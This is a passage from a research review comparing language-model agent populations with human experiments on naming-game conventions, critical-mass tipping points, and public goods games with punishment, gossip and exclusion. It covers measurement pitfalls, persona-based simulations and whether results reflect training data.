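Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, ran the game online with groups of 24, 48 and 96 people. Players earned 50 cents for a match and lost 25 cents for a mismatch. They didn't know how large their group was. They could type any name they liked, and every group came up with more names than it had members.

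When anyone could meet anyone, every group ended up with a single name. In the groups of 24, more than 60 per cent of players were using the winning name by round 12, and it reached everyone between rounds 20 and 22. The researchers also had people choose from a shuffled list of ten names, which is closer to the version agents play, and the results were the same.

Groups in which each player had only four fixed neighbours did not reach agreement. Their players did better at first, in some cases matching half the time by round 4, but different neighbourhoods settled on different names. After 25 rounds, players still matched less than 75 per cent of the time, and on average only about a third of the group used the most popular name.

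### How many people it takes to change the name

The *critical mass* is the smallest share of committed dissenters that overturns an established convention. To measure it, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, divided 194 people into ten groups of 20 to 30. Once a group had agreed on a name, confederates of the researchers began entering a different one every time. The convention counted as overturned if more than half of the other players adopted the new name.

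In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25 per cent, and all five attempts failed. On average, only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, the confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, and at least 72 per cent of the other players switched. In one pair of groups, the group that switched had just one more confederate than the group that did not. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent, so researchers often give the human critical mass as 21 to 25 per cent.

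This range is less precise than it looks, because it is the gap between two of the dissenting-minority sizes tested rather than a statistical interval, and it comes from only ten groups. Small groups also limit which sizes can be tested. The *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) point out that a group of 20 can have four dissenters (20 per cent) or five (25 per cent), but nothing in between.

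The researchers also built a mathematical model in which each player chooses the name that partners used most often in recent games. With a memory of about 12 games, this rule correctly predicted 80 per cent of people's choices. In the model, the critical mass is about 24 per cent, but only for large groups that play for a long time. Over about 45 rounds, the length of the experiment, any minority between 20 and 30 per cent might succeed or fail.

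Memory also affects how large a minority must be to change a convention. In the model, players who remember 100 games hold out against minorities of up to 40 per cent, while players with short memories give way to smaller ones. Centola and colleagues therefore warn against treating 25 per cent as universal, and estimates from outside the laboratory vary much more widely.

### Agents playing the same game

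Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of 24 agents play the game, with the same language model running every agent in a group. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, all released in 2023 or 2024.

Each agent chose from ten letters, which the software listed in a new random order every time. The prompt gave the agent its last five games, including both players' letters and the points scored (100 for a match, −50 for a mismatch). It described a game between two players and did not mention a larger group.

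Groups running on each of the four models agreed on a letter. They did so by about round 15, except for the Llama 2 groups, which took longer. In further tests with Llama 3, groups of up to 200 agents agreed, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters. As in the human groups, several options were about equally popular at first, and then one quickly took over.

The agents' 15 rounds may not be comparable to the 20 to 22 that people needed, because the two studies may define a round differently. In the human game, each person has one turn per round. A later paper by some of the same researchers defines a round as having as many interactions as there are agents in the group. Each interaction involves two agents, so each agent has two turns per round on average. If Ashery and colleagues used the same definition, their agents had taken about 30 turns each by round 15 and were slower than the people.

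Agents also seem to choose in a broadly similar way to people. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) compared two rules that might explain the choices of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. A rule based on partners' recent choices fitted the agents' behaviour better than one based on which letters had earned the agent the most. Centola and colleagues' rule for people also uses partners' recent choices.

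A clearer difference is which letter becomes the convention. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, Llama 3 groups always settled on A, because individual agents already preferred it. With a choice of ten letters, individual Llama 2 and Claude agents showed no significant preference on their first move, but their groups still settled on some letters far more often than others.

### How neutral agents produce a biased group

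To find out where this preference came from, the researchers cut the choice to two letters, Q and M. With no memory, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in 10,000 trials, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. After one game, an agent almost always kept its letter if it had matched its partner's, and almost always switched to its partner's letter if it hadn't. Averaged over the four possible memories, the chance of choosing M was 48.7 per cent, still close to even.

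A preference appears after two games. The table pairs each common memory with its mirror image, in which Q and M are swapped. An agent with no preference would have the same percentage in both columns.

| The agent's first two games | Last partner chose M: chance that the agent now chooses M | Last partner chose Q: chance that the agent now chooses Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch, switch letter, mismatch | 84.8% | 45.1% |
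| Mismatch, switch letter, match | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Match, then mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Two matches | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Average | 94.6% | 81.9% |

If all eight memories are equally common, the chance of choosing M is now 56.3 per cent. Almost four fifths of the imbalance toward M comes from the first row, where the agent has failed twice and has no clear guide. There, the agent usually copies a partner who chose M but copies a partner who chose Q less than half the time.

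M became the convention in all 40 runs. Testing these agents one at a time, with no memory, would not reveal their preference for M, because it appears only after mixed experiences. The preference then reinforces itself, since each agent that chooses M gives its partner a reason to choose M next time.

M also won all 40 runs with Llama 3, although individual agents chose it slightly less than half the time on their first move. It won 36 of 40 runs with Llama 2 and 26 of 40 with Claude. Ashery and colleagues count all four models as biased, but the evidence for Claude is weak, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time.

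When the same letter wins every run, the convention fails one of Anagnou and Salge's tests for a norm, which is that similar groups must be able to settle on different behaviour. The agents do coordinate, but the model effectively determines the result. Nobody knows whether human groups also drift towards particular names, and Ashery and colleagues call for experiments on people to find out.

### How many agents it takes to change the name

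In the next experiment, every agent began with a memory full of games in which both players had chosen the same letter. The researchers then added committed agents that always chose the other letter. The table shows how many it took to change the group's convention, according to the raw counts in Ashery and colleagues' supplement.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M, the letter that groups favour | Needed to overturn Q |
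|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The critical mass ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, excluding a value of zero for Llama 3.1 groups, which abandoned Q without any pressure. The upper end of that range is a majority, not a minority.

Claude comes closest to the human result, but differences between the two experiments make the comparison uncertain. The agents remembered five games (three for Llama 3), while people behaved as if they remembered about 12. In Centola and colleagues' model, a shorter memory lowers the critical mass, so agents that followed the human rule exactly should have a critical mass below 24 per cent. The standard for overturning a convention was also stricter for the agents, since 95 per cent of recent interactions had to be matches,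 whereas in the human experiment only more than half of the other players had to switch.

This standard is weak when the minority is tiny. One committed agent in a group of 48 takes part in only one interaction in 24, so if all the others ignored it and kept the old letter, about 96 per cent of interactions would still be matches, which is enough to pass. The success rate alone therefore can't support the 2 per cent figure. Ashery and colleagues also tracked how often agents chose the new letter, and a reader needs that curve to confirm that the group switched.

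### Did SILICA test the right sizes?

Bin Tareaf ran the naming game with the 12 small open-weight models in SILICA, again using 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five. Ten of the models formed a convention in at least 90 per cent of runs. Qwen1.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B never did in the standard set-up, although the larger version of Llama 3.1 had succeeded in the earlier study.

SILICA estimates the critical mass as the smallest minority tested that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. Of the seven models with an estimate, two had a critical mass of 20 per cent, two had 30 per cent and three had 40 per cent. For two more models, no minority succeeded at any size tested. Bin Tareaf concludes that none of the seven estimates falls inside the human range of 21 to 25 per cent.

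The conclusion depends on which minority sizes he tested. They ranged from 10 to 40 per cent, and every estimate is a multiple of ten. If the sizes rose in steps of ten points, no model's estimate could have fallen within the human range. A group that tips at 24 per cent would keep its convention when the minority was 20 per cent, abandon it at 30, and be recorded as tipping at 30. The two models with estimates of 30 per cent may therefore match people. The three at 40 probably do not, because their conventions survived a minority of 30 per cent.

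The paper shows one run with a minority of 25 per cent, but 20 per cent is already enough to tip the model in that run. If the paper also tested the other models at 25 per cent, the two with a recorded tipping point of 30 per cent are above the human range. Comparing models with people in groups of 24 would require testing both five committed agents (21 per cent) and six (25 per cent). A group of 100 would allow steps of one percentage point.

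Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) made much finer estimates in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. They simulated groups of 10,000 agents and located the critical mass to within one percentage point. Calling a language model for every move would cost too much at this scale, so they drew each move from tables of probabilities from earlier work by Flint and colleagues. With two words and a memory of five games, there are only 1,024 possible full memories, so the earlier researchers could give each model every memory and record how likely it was to choose each word.

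The agents chose between two words, such as "she" and "he" or "tall" and "short". The table gives the median critical mass across the word pairs when any agent could meet any other. It leaves out conventions that collapsed without dissenters.

| Model | To overturn the word that groups favour | To overturn the other word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 26.2% |
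| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 23.0% |

Two of these eight figures fall within the human range. But Llama 3.1's critical mass is 24 per cent in one direction and almost zero in the other, so a researcher who tested only the first direction would have reported a close match with people. A critical mass for agents is therefore of little use unless researchers measure it in both directions.

This lopsidedness may not set agents apart from people, who might well show it too if they preferred one name to the other. Centola and colleagues gave their confederates names that had often become conventions in earlier games, so that the old and new names would be about equally attractive. In their model, less than 10 per cent of the group could be enough to change the convention if players valued the new name twice as much as the old one.

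### How long does agreement take?

Convergence time depends on how many past interactions the agreement rule covers, as well as on its threshold. SILICA records a convention when at least 95 per cent of the last 50 interactions are matches. It cannot apply this rule until 50 interactions have taken place, so even a group that agrees from the first interaction has a convergence time of 50 interactions.

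To decide whether a minority has won, Ashery and colleagues look back over three times as many interactions as there are agents. Under that rule, the same group of 24 would score 72, and a group of 200 that also agreed immediately would score 600. The table adds an invented second group, which mismatches 100 times in a row and then always matches.

| Rule | Agrees from the start | Agrees after 100 mismatches |
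|---|---|---|
| First interaction after the last mismatch | 1 | 101 |
| 95 per cent of the last 50 | 50 | 148 |
| 95 per cent of the last 72 | 72 | 169 |

This matters for SILICA, because six of its models scored exactly 50. A simple mathematical version of the naming game takes a median of 2,076 interactions, so these agents look about 40 times faster. But 50 is the lowest possible score, and in the five models with detailed records, all of the first 20 interactions were already matches. The score can't show how quickly they agreed, or whether they had anything to negotiate. (Most of them slowed down when each agent saw the names in a different order, which is part of a wider dispute about whether such results come from the models' training or the set-up.)

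Other researchers define convergence differently. Passaro and colleagues require a success rate above 98 per cent. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, require that only one word survive in the group, so a single agent that keeps using another word can delay convergence indefinitely. Convergence times from different papers therefore cannot be compared until someone applies one rule to all the records. Reporting the number of turns per agent would also help, since "round" has more than one meaning.

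### What to do with runs that never converge

Some groups haven't agreed by the time the simulation stops, which in SILICA is after 3,000 interactions. Suppose seven of ten groups agree, after 100, 120, 150, 180, 200, 240 and 300 interactions, and the other three still haven't by 3,000.

| How the researcher treats the three failures | Result |
|---|---|
| Leaves them out and averages the rest | 184 |
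| Enters 3,000 for each and averages all ten | 1,029 |
| Enters 10,000 for each, after running them for longer | 3,129 |
| Takes the median of all ten | 220 |

The first figure leaves out the runs that failed to converge, and would look even better if the slower runs had failed too. The second and third depend mostly on how long the researcher let the simulation run. The median is the most useful, because it stays at 220 however long the three remaining runs would have taken to converge. It should appear beside the share of runs that converged, here 70 per cent, and the point at which the simulation stopped. If fewer than half of the runs converge, the researcher can say only that the median is longer than the limit.

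Passaro and colleagues report the share of runs that converged separately from how quickly those runs converged. De Nobili and colleagues report medians and interquartile ranges because a few of their runs take an extremely long time.

When a group hasn't agreed on a name, researchers can also check whether it is still slowly moving towards one or has frozen in a stable mixture, because more time will help only in the first case. With the words "young" and "old", Llama 3.1 agents reached agreement in small groups. But in groups of 1,000 or more where any agent could meet any other, Passaro and colleagues saw no run converge, even after 100,000 rounds.

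### Group size

A few lucky matches early on can decide which name wins in a small group, but in a large group luck averages out and the model's own tendencies decide. Flint, Aiello and colleagues found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) that deterministic equations predict the outcome above a critical group size, which depends on the model. For example, when GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he" in a group where any two could meet, "she" won 95 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 5,000 or more.

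Larger groups are therefore more predictable, but not necessarily more neutral. Flint and colleagues found that interaction could strengthen a preference that individual agents already had, create a new one or reverse the original. A researcher can't predict what 10,000 agents will do by testing one agent or scaling up a result from 24.

Group size has a slightly different effect when agents exchange opinions instead of names. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested three models in groups of 20 to 500 agents. As the groups grew, the majority's influence stayed the same or increased slightly, while the model's own leaning towards one opinion tended to weaken. A large group may therefore be at least as likely as a small one to get stuck on an opinion that its members would not have chosen individually.

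The human experiments provide little evidence about the effect of group size at this scale. The largest group in Centola and Baronchelli's study had 96 people, and it agreed about as quickly as the groups of 24.

### Memory and randomness

A longer memory often makes it harder for a group to agree. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 16 agents in eight networks, gave each agent three fixed neighbours, and let it remember two, five or ten games. The longer the memory, the more letters were still in use at the end, because agents held on to outdated experience.

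The effect on speed depended on the network. Some networks were well connected throughout, while others had tight clusters joined by a few bridges. The table shows how many interactions it took for the number of surviving letters to stabilize.

| Memory | Well-connected networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| Two games | 419 | 926 |
| Ten games | 615 | 190 |

Groups with long memories and clustered networks settled fastest, but they were not the best at agreeing. They settled quickly because each cluster fixed on its own letter. Their agents still matched in 89 per cent of interactions because most of them rarely met anyone from another cluster. A researcher who looked only at speed or success rate could mistake this for a shared convention, but counting the surviving letters would show that the group had split.

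The randomness of the model's output also affects how quickly a group agrees. De Nobili and colleagues varied the *temperature*, the setting that controls this randomness, in a version of the game where one agent proposes a word and the other says yes or no. Higher temperatures slowed agreement in groups running on Llama 3.1-8B, whose agents started to accept unfamiliar words at random. The same change hardly affected Mistral 7B groups and sped up Phi-3 groups. At the lowest temperature, Phi-3 agents often failed to recognise a word they already knew, collected more than 30 words each, and had not agreed after 175,000 interactions.

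### Who meets whom

Limiting people to a few fixed neighbours prevented them from reaching agreement within the experiment's 25 or so rounds. The agents in Passaro and colleagues' simulations usually agreed under similar conditions, but they had up to 100,000 rounds. Three of the four models were slowest when each agent had four random neighbours. In the most extreme case, agreement took 12 times as long as when any two agents could meet. The human groups might also have agreed with more rounds, so these results do not show that people and agents differ.

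Fixed neighbours can also change the outcome. GPT-4o groups almost always settled on "she" when any agent could meet any other, but when each agent had four random neighbours, they settled on "he" in most runs, and in every run with 100,000 agents. On the same kind of network, the Llama 3.1 groups that had been stuck between "young" and "old" agreed every time. When the researchers reshuffled the neighbours before each interaction, the groups got stuck again. Agents evidently needed to meet the same partners repeatedly to build local agreement that could then spread.

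In a network, a small minority can also win by holding the positions with the most connections. In a network where a few agents had many connections and most had only a few, the median critical mass was 16 per cent when the committed agents were placed at random. It was 35 per cent when they had the fewest connections and 3 per cent when they had the most. A group where everyone mixes freely, as in the human experiment, can't show this effect because every position in it is the same.

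## Do agents cooperate and punish as people do?

The *public goods game*, the shared-pot game in SILICA, tests whether agents will give something up for their group. Small language models often start out contributing much as people do, but they tend to keep contributing when people would stop, and letting them punish one another doesn't bring them closer to human behavior. Researchers have come closer by adding instructions or details of how real people behaved. Newer and larger models vary too much for any single result to describe them all.

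### One round of the game

In the game SILICA uses, each of four players has 20 tokens a round, and every token in the shared pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. In some versions, players then see what the others gave and can pay one token to take three from another player. In this invented round, the last column shows what happens if Ana, Ben and Cleo each spend two tokens punishing Dan.

| Player | Puts in | Keeps | Gets from the pot | Earns | Earns after punishment |
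|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Ben | 10 | 10 | 16 | 26 | 24 |
| Cleo | 10 | 10 | 16 | 26 | 24 |
| Dan | 0 | 20 | 16 | 36 | 18 |
| Group | 40 | 40 | 64 | 104 | 80 |

Without punishment, Dan earns the most by giving nothing. Each player would earn 32 tokens if everyone gave everything and 20 if nobody gave anything. The fishing village that Gupta and colleagues built poses the same dilemma, except that its lake can run dry.

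People's contributions typically start near half of their tokens and then fall, partly because many people are *conditional cooperators*, who give roughly what others give. One player who gives nothing can therefore lower everyone else's contributions. Suppose three players start at 10 tokens and then each give the average of what the other players gave in the previous round, while a fourth always gives nothing. The three will each give 6.7 tokens in the second round, 4.4 in the third and 3.0 in the fourth.

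Punishment can sustain cooperation among people. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that people punish free riders heavily even though it costs them money and brings them no material benefit. The further a free rider falls below the group's standard, the heavier the punishment. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, puts human contributions in the last round at 15.2 tokens when players can punish and 3.0 when they can't.

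Higher contributions don't always leave people better off. In the invented round, punishment costs the group 24 tokens, which leaves it with no more than if nobody had contributed. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested 360 versions of the game on 7,100 people. In their first set of experiments, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of the tokens available. But groups' earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everyone contributes everything. Depending on the rules, punishment raised earnings by as much as 43 per cent or cut them by as much as 44 per cent. Whether players could chat was the best predictor of punishment's effect.

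These groups contributed far more than half their tokens even without punishment. A human reference value for this game therefore applies only to the rules it was measured under, and agents must play by the same rules for a fair comparison.

### Agents that keep contributing

Eight of the 11 SILICA models with enough data passed the equivalence test for the first round, and none passed it for the last. The table gives average contributions as a share of the tokens available.

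| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Rule-based conditional cooperator | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Seven models ended the game contributing more than they had at the start, and three didn't change. Only Qwen3-32B's contributions declined, and they started far below the human level. The conditional cooperator in the second row, a short program with no language model, came closer to the human decline than any of the 11 models did.

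Teo found the same problem in six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older model family. He tested 360 combinations of model size, output randomness, instruction wording and other settings. In the human dataset he used, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens each round. No combination reproduced that decline, and the average contribution rose slightly at every model size.

Teo also asked the models how much they would give if the others each gave a certain amount. For every extra token from the others, the largest model added between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens, depending on the randomness setting, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for human conditional cooperators. A researcher who asked only this question could conclude that the model cooperates for the same reason people do.

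Teo thinks contributions stay flat because the models retrieve a standard response to this type of game and stick to it, without updating their beliefs from round to round. But contributions can also stay flat when agents respond to one another. If the free rider in the earlier example had also been a conditional cooperator starting at 10 tokens, all four players would have kept giving 10 in every round. Qwen3-14B's groups showed this pattern, giving exactly half on average in every run. A researcher could test whether the agents react by adding a player programmed to give nothing.

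### Punishment that doesn't raise contributions

In SILICA, allowing punishment lowered last-round contributions by up to 53 percentage points in four of the nine models that could be compared. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions stayed the same. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents respond to being punished in the opposite way to people.

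Agents may also punish the wrong players. In three of the six model sizes that Teo tested, agents who contributed more received more punishment. This also happens in some human groups, and it removes the incentive to contribute. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, but its groups still contributed half a token less in the last round with punishment than without it. Teo treats the pattern as tentative because it changed with the wording of the instructions. His software also counted unreadable replies as decisions not to punish.

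Punishment also had little room to raise contributions. In people, it counters a decline in contributions that most of these models never showed. Without punishment, four of SILICA's models were already contributing at least 97 per cent of their tokens by the last round. The results show that agents can waste money on punishment, but testing whether they can use it to uphold a norm would again require the programmed free rider.

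### Rebuilding two human experiments

Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, looked for the simplest agent that would reproduce the results of two published experiments with people. Their agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Before each decision, the agent answered a few questions about its situation, and the answers went into the prompt for the decision. The researchers added questions only when a simpler design failed.

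The first experiment was about *third-party punishment*, in which someone who hasn't been harmed pays to punish a selfish person. A player with $10 gives nothing to a partner. An observer can pay $2 to take $6 from that player. A newcomer then decides how much money to entrust to the observer. The experimenter triples that amount, and the observer chooses how much to return. In the human study, by Jordan and colleagues, newcomers put more trust in observers who had punished, and those observers did return more.

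The simplest agents punished in every case, which left no non-punishers to compare them with. Cross and colleagues therefore gave each agent a persona, such as an altruistic charity director or a ruthless executive. This produced some non-punishers, but newcomers trusted observers equally whether or not they had punished. The newcomers distinguished punishers from non-punishers only after the researchers added a question about what sort of person the partner was. All amounts in the table are percentages of what the player could have sent or returned.

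| | People | Agents with personas | Agents with personas and the partner question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to punishers | 61.9 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| Sent to non-punishers | 45.5 | 48.0 | 41.0 |
| Standard deviation of amounts sent to punishers | 37.4 | 17.1 | 12.8 |
| Returned by punishers | 45.3 | 59.0 | 55.0 |
| Returned by non-punishers | 36.9 | 48.9 | 45.0 |

Punishing raised trust by 16.46 percentage points among people and by 9.00 among the final agents, about half as much. Measured in standard deviations, however, the effect was larger in the agents (about 0.6) than in people (about 0.4), because the agents' choices varied much less than people's. Whether the simulation understated or exaggerated the human effect therefore depends on the unit used.

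The link between punishing and returning money may partly result from how the researchers wrote the personas. Each persona in this experiment included the agent's tendency to cooperate, and the same description shaped both decisions. An agent described as cooperative is likely to punish selfishness and to return more money.

### Gossip and exclusion

The second experiment, from a human study by Feinberg and colleagues, was a public goods game in which players joined a new group of four each round. Each player received ten points a round, and the software doubled whatever the group contributed and split it equally among the members. In one version, players could send an anonymous note about a group member to that person's next partners. In another, they could also vote to exclude someone for a round. The table shows the average player's total contribution over six rounds, out of a possible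 60 points.

| | People | Agents from the first experiment | Agents with a strategy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 17.5 | 27.4 | 12.5 |
| Gossip | 29.8 | 35.5 | 30.4 |
| Gossip and exclusion | 42.9 | 36.7 | 35.8 |

Cross and colleagues tested for six effects seen in humans, which were the three pairwise differences between versions of the game and the trend over time in each version. Agents of the kind that had worked in the first experiment reproduced three of them. They contributed more in both gossip versions than in the basic game, and their contributions rose over time when exclusion was possible. But adding exclusion to gossip made no significant difference, and contributions didn't fall over time in the basic game.

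The researchers then added a question about the best strategy for maximising long-term earnings, which brought the total to five. The remaining failure was in the gossip version, where people's contributions fell over time but the agents' stayed flat. The effects also differed in size. Adding exclusion to gossip raised contributions by 13 points in people but only five in agents, whereas gossip alone had a larger effect on agents than on people. A simulation like this could lead a manager to rely on gossip and underrate exclusion.

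### Was the design adjusted until it fitted?

Researchers who try enough combinations of questions will find one that reproduces almost any set of results. Cross and colleagues reply that they kept the design as simple as possible, and that the final agents still reproduced both main findings of the first experiment. Not every added question would have improved the fit. When they also tried a question about the agent's emotions, agents contributed more with gossip alone than with gossip and exclusion, the reverse of the human result.

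The wording of the strategy question is a bigger worry than the number of attempts. The researchers told agents to maximise their own earnings "selfishly" and asked whether they should become more or less cooperative as the rounds went on. This comes close to suggesting the decline in cooperation that the researchers were trying to reproduce. In the public goods game in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, an instruction to maximise final earnings was enough to push contributions close to zero.

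When asked the same question in both games, the agents lowered their contributions in the basic game and raised them when exclusion was possible, so they were taking the rules into account. But the match with human behaviour doesn't explain why people behave as they do, because SILICA's conditional cooperator also reproduces the human decline by reacting to others, without any instruction to be selfish.

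The check against the first experiment is also weaker than it sounds. The strategy question in that experiment was a single line about the best strategy for reward, and it didn't mention selfishness or changing over time. The agents had already reproduced both findings without the question, so the check shows only that they still did so when a milder question was added.

New human data would be a better test, and Cross and colleagues made two predictions to check against it. In their simulation, the share of observers who punished fell from 64.8 to 48.9 per cent when nobody else would find out. A discussion before each round raised total contributions from 35.8 to 38.2 points. They call testing these predictions on people the most immediate way to strengthen the case for the agents. The test would have to measure the size of each effect, because earlier research had already suggested that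 some people punish in private and that communities can organise themselves to cooperate.

### Too little variety

The agents' narrow spread of choices in the trust experiment is typical. People's choices had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points, compared with about 29 for an even spread from 0 to 100 per cent, so many people sent nearly everything or nearly nothing. The agents mostly sent middling amounts. In SILICA, the average first contribution did not measurably vary between runs for five of the 11 models.

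Norms depend on differences between people. A group can punish free riders only if it has some, along with people willing to give up something to punish them. If every agent is moderately generous, the simulation never produces the free riding that the norm exists to deal with.

Making the model's output more random is a poor solution. Teo tested this in a game where players guess a number from 0 to 100 and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. People's guesses form clusters because some players think further ahead than others. His largest model answered 44.44 almost every time, even at the highest randomness setting. Randomness spread out the guesses of some other models, but only around a single value. Combining agents with different models and settings worked better. Their relative spread was 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people and 0.109 for a single set-up.

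Researchers can also base the differences between agents on how real people behaved. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), including Cross, used records from the human games of Alsobay and colleagues. A language model turned 3,691 players' records into profiles, with scores for traits such as how sharply someone cuts their contributions after others free-ride. Agents with these profiles then played under different rules, and the researchers compared their groups' earnings with those from 250 games played by other people.

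A score of 0 means no better than an uninformed guess, and a score of 100 means as close to the human data as a second sample of people would be.

| What the agents' prompts included | Score |
|---|---|
| No profile | −1.0 |
| Best of three general-purpose persona collections | 18.6 |
| One trait: cutting contributions after others behave badly | 65.5 |
| All traits that the record supported | 62.5 |

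The trait that helped most is close to conditional cooperation, which the agents in SILICA seemed to lack. This result is the best evidence so far that a simulated group can match people under rules it wasn't tuned on, though the interval around 65.5 is wide, from 38 to 68. The result is about earnings over a whole game, so it doesn't show that contributions fell as quickly as they do in human groups.

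The most useful trait also changed when Na and colleagues switched the language models that wrote and used the profiles. Profiles based on a different game, in which players request sums of money, made the simulation of the public goods game much worse than using no profile. A restaurant owner who wants to simulate tipping would therefore need records of how people tip, or of something very similar.

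### Good at surveys, poor at games

Detailed information about a person doesn't necessarily help predict how that person will play economic games. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, originally titled *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*) is a newer version of the interview study that Anthis and colleagues cite as a success. Its simulations run on Claude Opus 5.5. After a two-hour interview, participants answered surveys and played five economic games for real money, including a public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma. They repeated the surveys and games two weeks later.

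| Prediction based on | Survey answers predicted correctly | Average error in games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own answers or choices two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |
| Simulation with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Simulation with age, gender and other basic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| The same prediction for everyone | 59.3% | 0.28 |

The full simulation predicted people's survey answers about 92 per cent as accurately as their own answers two weeks later did. In the games, it did no better than predicting the average choice for everybody. The simulated players' choices were closer than the real players' to those that earn the most money, and the extra information didn't correct this. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal what people value but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

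Training a smaller model on other participants' answers and choices reduced the error in the games to 0.24, but it did so by predicting the same choice for nearly everyone. Judged by error alone, the simulation would seem to have improved, even though it had lost the differences between people that a study of norms needs.

### Larger and newer models

SILICA left out frontier models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among the 25 models it tested on 38 games. The models played as themselves, not as simulated people. Their cooperation rates in social dilemmas ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Human averages are around 37 per cent, both for cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once and for contributions in public goods games.

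The comparison with a human figure from a single round is rough, because most of the dilemmas lasted ten rounds. The frontier models also played only against programmed strategies, some of which always defect, while the smaller models played against one another as well. But the mix of opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's score, since it cooperated only 2 per cent of the time even after its partner had cooperated.

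The last round shows a clearer difference from people, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, between 10 and 20 per cent of people typically still cooperate in the last round, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, which was the last. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, though they may simply not reason backwards from the end of the game. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated only 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection, so its rate in the last round also depends heavily on how many of the programmed opponents were still cooperating.

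Frontier models respond strongly to how their partners behave. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated about 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent with exploitative ones. This improves on the small models that gave the same amount whatever happened. In the same study, older models without step-by-step reasoning varied much less than people.

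Newer models aren't reliably closer to people or further from them than older ones. In Affonso's tests, cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3. Both companies' models crossed the human average, so a researcher who tested only one version could have reported a match with people that no longer held for the next release.

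## Could the result come from the model's training or from the wording of the set-up?

Training and wording both affect the results, in some simulations more than the agents' interactions do. The model's training data may describe the experiment, or training may have given the model a preference that determines the outcome before the agents interact. Wording can matter just as much. In one experiment, turning a paragraph into a bullet list cut cooperation between two agents from 98 to 23 per cent. Researchers can test for these effects by changing something that shouldn't affect the outcome, such as the order of a list, or something that should, such as the payoffs.

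### The data-leakage dispute

*Data leakage* occurs when a model reproduces a result because the experiment was in its training text. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise this objection to Ashery and colleagues' naming game, in which groups of agents settled on a shared letter. Researchers have written a lot about coordination games, so the agents may have learned how such games usually end. They might be reaching agreement as people do or reproducing patterns from their training text, and their choices would look the same either way.

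To find out whether models recognise the game, Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each. They asked what the set-up resembled, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted the ending. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game with unusual symbols would help, because a model would still recognise its structure. They suggest inventing a completely new game, but researchers would then have to show that it captures something interesting about people.

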